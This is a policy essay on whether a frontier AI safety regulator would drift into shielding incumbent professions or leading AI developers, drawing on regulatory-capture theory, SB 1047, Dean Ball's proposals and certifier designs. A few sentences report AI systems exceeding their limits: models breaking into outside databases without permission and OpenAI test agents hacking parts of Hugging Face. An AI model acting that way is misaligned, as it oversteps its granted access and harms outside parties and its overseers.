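# Could a catastrophic-risk AI regulator drift into protecting incumbent industries?

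## What a frontier AI safety body is, and how an agency can drift

A frontier AI safety body is a public agency, or a private organization licensed by the government, that is responsible for preventing catastrophic harm from frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power used to train them. American legislative drafts define "catastrophic" fairly precisely. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress released in June 2026, sets the threshold at a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Harms such as a chatbot giving bad tax advice or putting tax advisers out of business fall well short of that threshold.

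Critics doubt that such a line would hold. They argue that an agency with authority over the most capable models would eventually use that authority to shield doctors, lawyers, schools, media companies or the big AI companies themselves from competition. How likely that is depends on what these bodies can do and why agencies depart from their purposes.

### The existing bodies, and which of them can block a model

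Of the dedicated bodies, only the EU AI Office has enforcement powers. It is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, the EU's general AI law, against providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this as the first public mention of recall in connection with actual incidents. The Office's early steps were milder, and it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

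The AI Office's remit also extends beyond catastrophic risk. 高 (2026) explained in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the Office about the provider's documentation, cybersecurity or copyright policy, and that any person or company can report a suspected breach. A newspaper publisher with a grievance about training data can therefore already take it to the Office in Brussels.

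The American counterpart is a small testing center in the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to heed its findings. The center had about $15 million to spend in 2026, including part of a loan.

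The US government has nevertheless blocked a model by another route. On June 12, 2026, it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to limit access to its two most powerful models to US nationals. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026). Transformer describes the measure as an export control that the Commerce Department formally imposed after a struggle among the president's advisers, with the testing center playing only a peripheral part. This matters for estimating what a new regulator would add, because the government can already take a frontier model off the market without a body whose mandate is confined to catastrophic risk.

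A voluntary scheme runs alongside that power. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before the first outside partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard for which models are covered and decides which ones meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes this arrangement because no outsider can catch a mistake.

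Britain's AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but by Transformer's figures it has almost six times the American center's funding and more than three times its staff. It also appears to have more influence within its own government. OpenAI and Anthropic both list vulnerabilities that the British institute found in their recent models, but neither lists any found by the American center.

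Several US states have passed their own frontier AI laws. The leading ones are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, all three of which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) proposes to move to the federal level. They rely on published safety plans, incident reports and penalties, and a developer does not need a state's permission to release a model. Illinois goes furthest, because its bill was the only one of the three to require third-party audits, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted while the bill awaited the governor's signature. State bills with more ambitious powers have mostly failed, and the ones that passed tend to mirror what the industry already does, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

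Congress has not gone as far as the states. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would direct the Commerce Department to license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private assessors that check how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A rival bill from the same month would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

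### Two groups of incumbents

The word "incumbent" covers two groups in this debate, and arguments about one often get carried over to the other without notice. Threatened industries are the established professions and businesses that would lose income if AI did their work, such as law, medicine, teaching and the media. Leading developers are the few companies that train frontier models. In the United States there are five to ten of them, by the count of Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. (Dean Ball, the first of the two, is also the best-known holder of the view that drift is close to certain.)

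Suppose a safety body ruled that a frontier model may draft a contract only if a licensed lawyer then checks it. Law firms would keep much of their fee income. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a large part of a market they hope to win, and would fight the rule. They would have far less reason to fight a rule requiring every new model to pass $50 million of tests before release, since they can afford tests that a start-up cannot. That second rule would not help law firms, and might make their software more expensive. A regulator that sides with one group may well be acting against the other, so a history of agencies protecting the firms they license is only weak evidence of whether this one would protect lawyers.

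### Why small groups tend to win

The modern theory starts with the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state has the power to compel, which no private firm has, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, fix prices, and hold back substitutes for its product. As an example of the last, Stigler noted that butter producers would like to see margarine suppressed. Industries threatened by AI are in a similar position, since a model that drafts wills is a substitute for a lawyer's work. One of Stigler's statistical tests also involved a substitute, the truck as an alternative to rail. It compared the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, and found tighter limits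 where trucks competed more directly with the railroads.

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) had already explained most of why a legislature would go along with this, even though consumers far outnumber producers. Invented figures for the contract rule illustrate the problem. Ten million households buy legal drafting, and the rule costs each of them $30 a year, or $300 million in all. Two hundred law firms gain $1 million each, or $200 million. The $100 million difference is a net loss to society, made up of the hours lawyers spend checking documents that were already fine and the wills that people never get around to making.

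Suppose each side could fund a $10 million campaign that would move the odds of the rule's adoption by 30 percentage points in its favor. The campaign is worth 0.3 × $200 million = $60 million to the firms, so each firm can put in $50,000 and expect $300,000 back. It is worth 0.3 × $300 million = $90 million to the households, or $9 each for an outlay of $1. The households would get the better return, but they won't fund the campaign because no single household's dollar changes the outcome, hardly any of them have heard of the rule, and collecting each dollar from ten million strangers would cost more than a dollar. The law firms can raise the money through their bar association, which already collects dues.

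Smaller groups are even easier to organize. If the same $200 million went to five AI developers, each would expect to gain $12 million from the campaign, so it would be worthwhile for any one of them to pay the whole $10 million alone. A group of five to ten firms is about the easiest kind of interest group to organize.

But the example leaves out one loser, the AI company whose product the lawyers must now check. Unlike a scattered household, that company has lobbyists, a great deal of money and a direct stake in the rule. Olson's reasoning predicts that lawyers will beat their clients, but not who wins when lawyers face OpenAI, because both sides are small and have a lot to lose.

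Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, made the theory less absolute in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976). In his model, politicians want votes and money from both producers and consumers, so they give producers some of what they ask for and stop when consumers start to notice. If the contract rule cost each household $30, voters might not object, but at $300 they might vote someone out of office. Peltzman also expected regulation to favor producers when their business is bad and consumers when it is good. If that is right, the pressure to protect a profession from AI would be strongest when AI was taking its income.

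Protective rules also pass because they rarely look protective. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the pattern in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers liked the same laws because they closed legal sellers for a day. The Baptists made the public case, and the bootleggers had a reason to help quietly. In AI policy, the people who fear catastrophe are the obvious Baptists, and either group of incumbents could play the bootlegger. But a bootlegger's support is not evidence that the Baptists are wrong. A rule against releasing a model that helps people build biological weapons may be sound even if the developer's competitors welcome it.

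### Drift without capture

An agency drifts when its work moves away from the purpose for which its statute was passed. One cause is capture, in which an interest group steers the agency away from the public interest through its own actions. At least three other causes can produce similar results without any lobbyist being involved.

An agency may drift because its officials want more to do. William Niskanen, in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971), modeled agency heads as trying to enlarge their budgets. A safety body that has seen no catastrophe for five years will find it harder to justify its funding, and taking on job losses or bad medical advice would give its staff new work. Niskanen's model is too simple, though. James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than size, and turn down tasks that would bring them controversy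 or rivals. Policing AI in medicine would bring both, so the head of a safety body might not want the job.

An agency can also drift because the politicians in charge change. Political scientists distinguish two kinds of drift, which Kenneth Shepsle compared in *Bureaucratic Drift, Coalitional Drift, and Time Consistency* (1992). In bureaucratic drift, officials pursue their own aims against the wishes of the coalition that passed the law, as Niskanen's empire builder does. In coalitional drift, officials do what their political superiors ask, but those superiors have replaced the coalition that passed the law and want something different. The usual remedies conflict. Fixed terms and independent funding protect an agency from the next president, but they also make it harder for anyone to correct officials who pursue their own aims.

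The American AI testing center shows how exposed a safety body can be to political control. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. By November the center had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some critics fear that its findings will be softened in deference to the tech industry, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Congress has never written the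 center's duties into law, so these changes are not strictly drift from a statute, but the lack of a statute is a large part of why the center was so easy to rearrange.

Finally, the legislature can change the agency's job. An agency that enforces the new law is following its mandate, even if the law's original sponsors would have been dismayed by the result. The EU has already amended its AI Act through a package known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, as 高 reported. These changes eased the law in one area and extended it in another, but neither has much to do with catastrophic risk from frontier models. A future Congress could similarly add "serious economic disruption" to a definition of catastrophic risk, and threatened industries could then benefit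 without any regulator bending a rule.

The causes of drift need different remedies. Limits on lobbying and on hiring from industry help reduce capture, but they don't stop a president from firing the director or a legislature from rewriting the mandate.

### How to tell protection from safety

Because many causes of drift look alike from outside, a claim of capture needs a standard of proof. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed one in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), a collection written partly in response to scholars' and journalists' loose use of the word. They define capture as the repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging capture should first give an account of the public interest that others can contest, then show that policy moved away from it and toward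 the industry, and finally show that the industry sought the change and plausibly caused it. Showing that a rule benefits an industry is not enough. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a different agency, from weak capture, where the regulation is worse than it should be but still worth having.

That is a demanding standard, and intent is often impossible to document. It also speaks of the *regulated* industry, whereas a frontier safety body would not regulate doctors or lawyers at all. For judging single decisions a plainer test is more useful. From here on, a rule or decision counts as protecting incumbents if it meets three conditions:

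1. It burdens the newcomer. Against a threatened industry the newcomer is the company selling AI that does the same work; against the leading developers it is a smaller or later developer.
2. The risk that the agency cites does not support it.
3. It benefits an established group that one can name.

The test ignores motive, so it can identify protection without establishing that the agency has been captured. The $50 million testing rule burdens start-ups and benefits leading developers, but if the tests really detect whether a model can help build a biological weapon, the rule fails the second condition and counts as a safety rule with an unfortunate side effect. If half the money goes on paperwork with no bearing on any such danger, that half counts as protection. The second condition is easier to apply when a statute defines the risk with a number, such as 50 casualties, than when it refers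 to harm to society, because almost any rule can be defended as preventing harm to society.

The order against Anthropic's models does not appear to meet the test. It plainly burdened Anthropic, but the second condition is in dispute. The government said it had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models, and Anthropic replied that the flaw was not serious enough to justify the order. The third condition is not met on the public evidence, because no law firm, hospital or publisher gained anything identifiable, and the administration also held up a model from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, before approving it. Albergotti suggested the order may have been retribution for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. If so, it was a serious abuse of power, but the test does not cover it because it did not protect an incumbent.

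## The view that drift is close to certain

Dean Ball has made the best-known case that a frontier safety body would end up shielding threatened industries. He was an independent policy writer when he first made it, later worked on AI in the Trump White House, and is now at OpenAI. In *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball (2024) wrote that a regulator of AI models would, over the years, almost certainly obstruct many good uses of the technology. His claim was about such regulators in general, but his template was SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill then before the California legislature. It would have required developers of models that cost over $100 million to train to guard against disasters such as mass-casualty weapons and $500 million cyberattacks. It would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to receive their safety paperwork.

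Ball started from two assumptions that he thought most readers would grant. The first is that over the next 10 to 20 years, and perhaps sooner, AI will probably clash with the economic interests of entrenched groups that have political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. The second is that regulators feel political pressure, either from those groups directly or from politicians who answer to them. He thought the incentives of the people who work at the agency would then lead it to protect those groups, even if nobody involved was corrupt.

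### The teachers' union and the filing cabinet

Ball asks the reader to imagine being a new employee of the Division. The Division couldn't approve or reject models, and its staff's formal duties would be to receive and file safety certificates. If AI-assisted attacks turn out to be common, the job may still be smaller than it sounds, because the FBI won't leave the investigation of a sabotaged wastewater plant to a small office in Sacramento. If the attacks never come, the staff will have hardly anything to do. An ambitious employee will want to show that the new agency is worth having, and will look for something to police.

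Meanwhile, parents start homeschooling their children with AI, or send them to private schools that use it to keep fees down. Public schools lose pupils, some close, and staff lose their jobs. Teachers' unions are among the strongest political forces in California, so the state's politicians treat this as an emergency. Ball expected large general-purpose models to outperform specialized teaching software, so the Division would oversee the AI doing the teaching.

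The union and its allies in the legislature therefore ask the Division whether the models are biased, whether they follow the state curriculum, and what happens when a child asks how to make a bomb. The Division has no authority over most of this, but it is the state's expert on frontier models, and the legislators control its budget.

The employee then goes back to the filing cabinet, which holds each developer's certificate. Each developer has certified, in effect, that it can reasonably assure the state that its model is safe, with a reasonable margin for error. Experts disagree about what good safety practice is, so a motivated reader can find fault with almost any certificate. The Division, or the state attorney general, sends a stern letter, then a subpoena, and perhaps files a civil suit. Whatever the judge decides, legislators can reward the Division in the next session with more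 staff and wider powers.

A suit like this would meet all three conditions for protection set out earlier. It burdens the company selling AI schooling, is not justified by a risk of mass casualties, and benefits public school teachers.

### What happened to the Division

The story has a practical difficulty, because suing the developer of a general-purpose model is a clumsy way to help teachers. A ruling that took the model off the market would also take it away from hospitals, banks and everyone else who relied on it, and those customers would object loudly.

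Ball found a more precise tool in the bill's rules on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. Companies that sell AI tutoring, for example, often fine-tune a frontier model. The version of SB 1047 that Ball read covered an original model only if it cost at least $100 million to train. It set no minimum cost for fine-tuned versions, only a threshold for the computing power used in the fine-tuning, which the Division could change at any time. Ball saw no reason why the Division couldn't set a separate threshold for each industry, or one low enough to cover virtually every model used in education or legal services. A start-up that had spent $20,000 adapting a model for algebra lessons might then have had to give the state a safety certificate.

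He was right about the text, but the legislature soon rewrote it. Amendments in August 2024 dropped the Division and gave its main functions to a nine-member Board of Frontier Models within an existing state agency. The state could still adjust the computing threshold for fine-tuned models, but only for those that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune, so the algebra start-up would have been exempt. "Reasonable assurance" became "reasonable care", a standard familiar to courts from negligence cases. The attorney general could seek civil penalties only where a violation had done harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The final bill contained very little that a teachers' union could use. The episode shows that critics can get a dangerous clause removed if they spot it in time, though a later legislature could put one back.

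Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, so Ball's prediction was never tested. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who discussed the veto with Ball for Lawfare, thought the liability rules had caused most of the fight and led to the veto. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill took account of a model's size and cost but not whether it was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He was asking for more attention to places like schools and clinics, and Ball had expected politics to push in that direction. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept to catastrophic risk and created no new regulator.

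### One office for every grievance

The schools were only an example, and Ball told readers to substitute any well-connected group. He made the argument general in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He accepted the usual worry that regulated firms shape their own rules, but thought technology companies had rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He saw a larger danger from outside the industry. Schools and universities, health care, finance, law and the media all stand to lose from AI, and they include some of the most powerful lobbies in the country. A central regulator of frontier models would be a "legal chokepoint" where any of them could ask for slower development or less useful products. His example was a rule that a licensed professional must review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

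Ball conceded that almost any regulation of any technology runs this risk, but he claimed that a general-purpose technology makes it much worse. An agency that oversees aircraft hears from airlines, manufacturers, pilots and passengers, while one that oversees frontier models would hear from every white-collar profession. He also argued that whether to protect teachers from AI is a political choice, which legislators ought to make openly, and that a technical agency lets them avoid the vote by handing the choice to someone else.

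Some invented figures show how several uncertain attempts can make at least one success close to certain, and also where the argument is weak. Suppose five groups each have a 40% chance of winning a protective decision, provided that the statute gives the agency some power suited to the purpose. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. With ten groups at 10% each, it would still be about 65%.

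But all the groups need the same opening in the statute. If there is an 80% chance that the law contains one, the overall figure for the five groups is 0.8 × 92%, or about 74%. If careful drafting cuts the chance of an opening to 20%, the overall figure is about 18%, and extra lobbyists could never raise it above 20%. The calculation also treats the groups' attempts as independent, but a director who turns away the teachers will probably turn away the lawyers too.

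The groups also would not always be on the same side. A hospital that fears AI diagnosis may still want AI to draft its contracts cheaply, and the law firm that fears losing that work may want lower medical bills. Each group is a customer for the AI that threatens the others, so an agency that blocked a whole model to protect one group would anger the rest. The risk of drift is greatest for narrow rules that affect a single profession, like the one requiring a licensed reviewer.

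### How Ball's position has changed

In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Ball said he was still worried, as he had been in 2024. He called a government body overseeing the frontier developers "a very dangerous thing", because so many interest groups would try to repurpose it. But he was less sure of the outcome. He said the politics of AI had been healthier than he had expected two years earlier, and he would not necessarily predict overregulation of this kind. He also accepted that society might want to protect some human jobs, provided it did so deliberately.

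By then he also took the catastrophic risks more seriously. Within about a month of the late amendments to SB 1047, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and Ball concluded that much stronger capabilities were close. He supported SB 53, which he saw as a modest step. He and Ramakrishnan had earlier argued that the law should apply to large AI developers as companies instead of to particular models or uses. Such a law would largely avoid the fine-tuning problem, since a small tutoring firm isn't a large developer no matter whose model it adapts.

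Ball went further after the events of June 2026. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that he thought the new executive order on model testing was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". After the government restricted Anthropic's models, Ball (2026) complained in *Leviathan Waking* that hurried officials with a grudge against the company had made a technical judgment about a flaw in its safeguards. He wanted Congress to pass a law binding both industry and government. He pointed out that the Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only on grounds listed in its statute, must explain its decision in writing, and faces appeals that can reach court. He denied wanting an "FDA for AI", but argued that technocratic institutions "mediate between the raw impulses of political actors and private enterprise".

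This is in tension with the 2024 essay, in which political pressure reached AI companies through the agency. Ball reconciles the two by leaving the technical work to private organizations. He set out the current version of that plan in *What Should Be Done* (Ball, 2026), where he also disclosed that he would soon be working for OpenAI. He had published his fear of a central regulator two years earlier, so the job can't explain it. But the job is a reason for more care with his preferred alternative, since OpenAI would be one of the companies that private auditors inspect.

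### Which steps hold up

Both of Ball's assumptions now look like observed facts. In the interview, he cited laws in Nevada and Illinois that stop chatbots from providing mental health services, which he regarded as plain interest-group politics. The White House's treatment of its own testing center leaves little doubt that officials in this field face political pressure. His guess that general-purpose models would do the teaching also seems right, given how many students use ordinary chatbots for their schoolwork.

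The middle of Ball's scenario is a prediction. He gave no historical case of a safety agency that took this path, and the scenario requires several people to make choices they might not make. The union has to think the Division is worth lobbying when it could ask the legislature for a law, as the opponents of AI therapy did. The head of the Division has to accept a fight over schools that could ruin the agency's reputation with engineers. A subpoena alone might scare off a school or an investor, so the agency doesn't have to win its suit, but the legal standard has to be vague enough for the agency to keep the case alive. SB 1047 had such a standard in June 2024 and a much tighter one by August.

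The prediction that the agency would have nothing to do has fared worst. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes once-hypothetical risks as now "serious, documented concerns", and reports models exploiting unknown software flaws and getting into outside databases without permission. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's test agents hacked parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) cites a report that AI companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents from their own experiments. Ball himself expects worse, and predicted in an October lecture that much of frontier AI governance would "be built in a state of crisis" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). The incidents so far fall far short of 50 deaths, but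 an agency that investigated near misses would have plenty of work.

Ball's answer in 2024 was that more powerful agencies would take over in a real emergency. The order against Anthropic's models partly supports this, since the specialist testing center had so little part in it. A safety body could have little to do during a crisis because other agencies had taken over its work.

An agency with real dangers to deal with won't have employees playing solitaire, but it will still face pressure on its budget. A busy agency can resist that pressure more easily, because it has results to show the legislature and because moving inspectors from cyberattacks to lesson plans would look reckless. But a crisis tends to leave an agency with stronger powers, perhaps including the power to hold back a model, and the agency keeps those powers when the crisis is over. An agency that gained strong powers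 after a scare and then had five quiet years may be more worrying than Ball's example of a weak new office looking for something to do.

The essay makes a good case that threatened industries will try to use a frontier safety body, but a weaker case that they will almost certainly succeed. Whether they succeed depends a lot on what the statute lets the agency demand, and that part of SB 1047 changed within a couple of months.

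### Private certifiers in exchange for legal protection

Ball's remedy is to break up the single office. Under the 2025 proposal, a government commission would license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. An AI developer could choose one, submit to yearly audits, and receive a certificate protecting it from tort suits (claims for damages over an injury or loss) when the harm came from a customer's misuse of its model. If a swindler used a certified model to defraud pensioners, they could sue the swindler but not the developer. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would never cover harm from the developer's own use of its models, so victims of a test that escaped the developer's control, as in the Hugging Face case, could still sue.

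The idea of competing private regulators comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their scheme requires each firm to choose a regulator but lets it switch. Ball's 2025 version was voluntary, and Congress is now considering a related scheme, the independent verification organizations in the FRONTIER Act.

Competition among certifiers is supposed to prevent drift by letting developers leave. If a teachers' union persuaded one certifier to examine lesson plans, a developer could move to another, or give up its certificate and accept the risk of litigation. The commission overseeing the certifiers could investigate them and revoke their licenses, but it would have no broad power to make rules, and the statute would limit it to considering the harms listed there. That last protection doesn't depend on the certifiers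 being private, since a legislature could put the same limits on a public agency.

The way out also depends on developers having a choice of certifiers, and the details that would allow this have since shifted. In *What Should Be Done* Ball allowed that government might make certification compulsory for the largest developers. He also imagined specialist bodies, such as one for cyber risks and another for biological ones. If certification were compulsory and only one body covered cyber risks, a developer could not switch to another. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might converge on a body resembling FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. There is only one FINRA, and a single organization like it for AI would bring back the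 chokepoint under private control.

A well-known problem with competition is that a certifier that depends on developers' fees has a reason to go easy on them. Hadfield and Clark discuss this danger of collusion, and rely on the government to check the private regulators' results and withdraw licenses. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, provides good evidence that the danger is real, from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. When factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, the auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. The researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. Reports became more truthful, and the factories polluted less.

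Ball's main reply is a collective penalty. If a lax certifier overlooks a problem at one company and serious harm follows, the commission can revoke the certifier's license, and every developer it certified loses its legal protection at once. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a certifier with a reputation for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission might well hesitate to use it. With five to ten frontier developers and perhaps three certifiers, one revocation could expose a third of the industry to lawsuits overnight. He also suggested that certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, that people who recently worked in the industry stay off the boards, and that the law cap the proportion of staff with an industry background.

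Another criticism is that the auditors would only check whether developers follow safety plans they wrote themselves. Ball concedes this but replies that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard, that the developers are currently best placed to try, and that auditors working inside the companies would learn enough to improve on the first versions. This is a reasonable way to begin, but it gives the developers a lot of influence over what counts as safe. They already want a larger part in governing themselves, and *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the leading companies are building a national structure to do so.

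The Gujarat experiment suggests a stronger safeguard than any of Ball's, which is to have a public body assign certifiers to developers and pay them from a common fund. But developers could then no longer leave a certifier that had begun asking about lesson plans, and the freedom to leave was the main protection against the teachers' union. A legislature that wants strict certifiers has to restrict that freedom somewhat, because keeping it intact makes certification easier for the leading developers.

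## The view that the leading AI developers would be the ones protected

Some critics of a frontier safety body expect it to end up working for the companies it regulates, such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. This worries them more than the possibility that it will protect teachers and lawyers. Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, wants more AI regulation, but in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (2026) he warned against locking in a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense. Jai Ramaswamy, chief legal officer of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants far less regulation but has much the same fear. He complained in The Information that big technology companies had used a series of Senate forums to push for licensing that would largely cut out competitors.

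These complaints can mean two things. A safety body might be too lenient with every developer it oversees and approve models it should have held back. The public would bear more risk, but a start-up would benefit from the leniency along with Google. Or the body might make demands that large developers can meet and small ones can't. Only the second meets the earlier test for protecting incumbents, because leniency toward every developer puts no burden on newcomers.

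### Why the regulator would depend on the developers

A safety body must know whether a model can help someone build a pathogen, and most of the people who can test for that work at AI companies. The Council on Foreign Relations calls this talent the scarcest resource a new body would need. Outside testers also need access to the model, which developers now grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Testers who hope to get access to the next model therefore have a reason not to embarrass the company over the current one.

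Pay makes the dependence worse. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, put the going rate for a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, which no civil service pays. A government tester could therefore get a large raise by joining a company whose models she tests, and might not want to make enemies there. Banning such moves would also keep out people who know how the models work. The American testing center lost Collin Burns because he had once worked for Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*

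If developers fund the body, they may expect some sympathy in return, as the factories in Gujarat got from the auditors they hired. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies issuing securities paid the agencies that rated them. It proposes that only non-industry money fund the writing of safety standards, while developers pay for shared testing equipment.

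In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) described how accountants dealt with a similar problem. The profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973, which he says operated as a club for a quarter of a century. In 2001, under pressure from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the committee became a board whose full-time members gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. The industry still provided funding, but it no longer directly paid the people who wrote the rules.

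Dependence of these kinds mostly leads to leniency, but compliance costs could shut out competitors because much of the cost is the same for a large company as for a small one. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million a year, a developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.25% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend 50%.

### What researchers have found so far

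For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The interviewees included current and former congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers, mostly in the United States. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The researchers asked what the public interest required of AI regulation and what the companies wanted from it, then showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

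Most interviewees feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said that developers weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet turned their products into successful businesses. The other thought such barriers hardly mattered when a training run cost a billion dollars. A former congressional staffer gave a more worrying account, in which a large company asks for a law requiring what it already does, so it avoids new expense while its competitors have to spend money to comply.

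Agenda-setting was the most common channel of influence, coming up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It includes telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or persuading them to treat a company's voluntary safety policy as the natural model for a law. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academia in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. The former staffer compared debating technical details with AI companies to debating strategy with the military, which has all the statistics and can always produce more.

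This is good evidence of what well-placed outsiders believed in early 2024, but it can't establish that companies captured anything. The sample was small and not random, and most interviewees didn't think that American AI policy was captured at the time. The evidence is also dated. OpenAI and Anthropic now have large businesses to defend, which removes one interviewee's reason for thinking they had no interest in barriers. No interviewee thought companies were then trying to shape the structure of regulatory institutions, but by the summer of 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each published a design for one.

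Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for corporate influence in news coverage instead. The team, led from Trinity College Dublin, listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology, and searched 100 articles for them. Colleagues had collected 25 of the articles, and the other 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team counted 249 instances, with at least one in all but 11 articles. The most common justification for resisting rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of the articles.

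The total of 249 is weak evidence of how much capture there is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that colleagues had picked and in 3% of the Reuters stories, so the result depends heavily on the choice of articles. Applying the categories also took a lot of judgment. Two people read each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they had no mechanism in common until they discussed their differences. Birhane and colleagues say their results don't show whether any of this activity changed a regulation, so by the standard of Carpenter and Moss they documented attempts at influence rather than capture.

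Their list includes companies using their market position to set standards or pressure competitors, but the arguments they recorded most often were for less regulation. Both studies therefore support the fear of a lenient regulator more than the fear of one that keeps out start-ups.

### The Hassabis proposal

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave critics a more concrete proposal to examine. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for a standards body modeled on FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulator. The industry would probably provide most of the money, because large-scale testing needs expensive staff and a lot of computing power. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis said independents would hold a majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis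 calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold on them would count as "Frontier-class". At first, developers would voluntarily hand over these models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, every frontier model, American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

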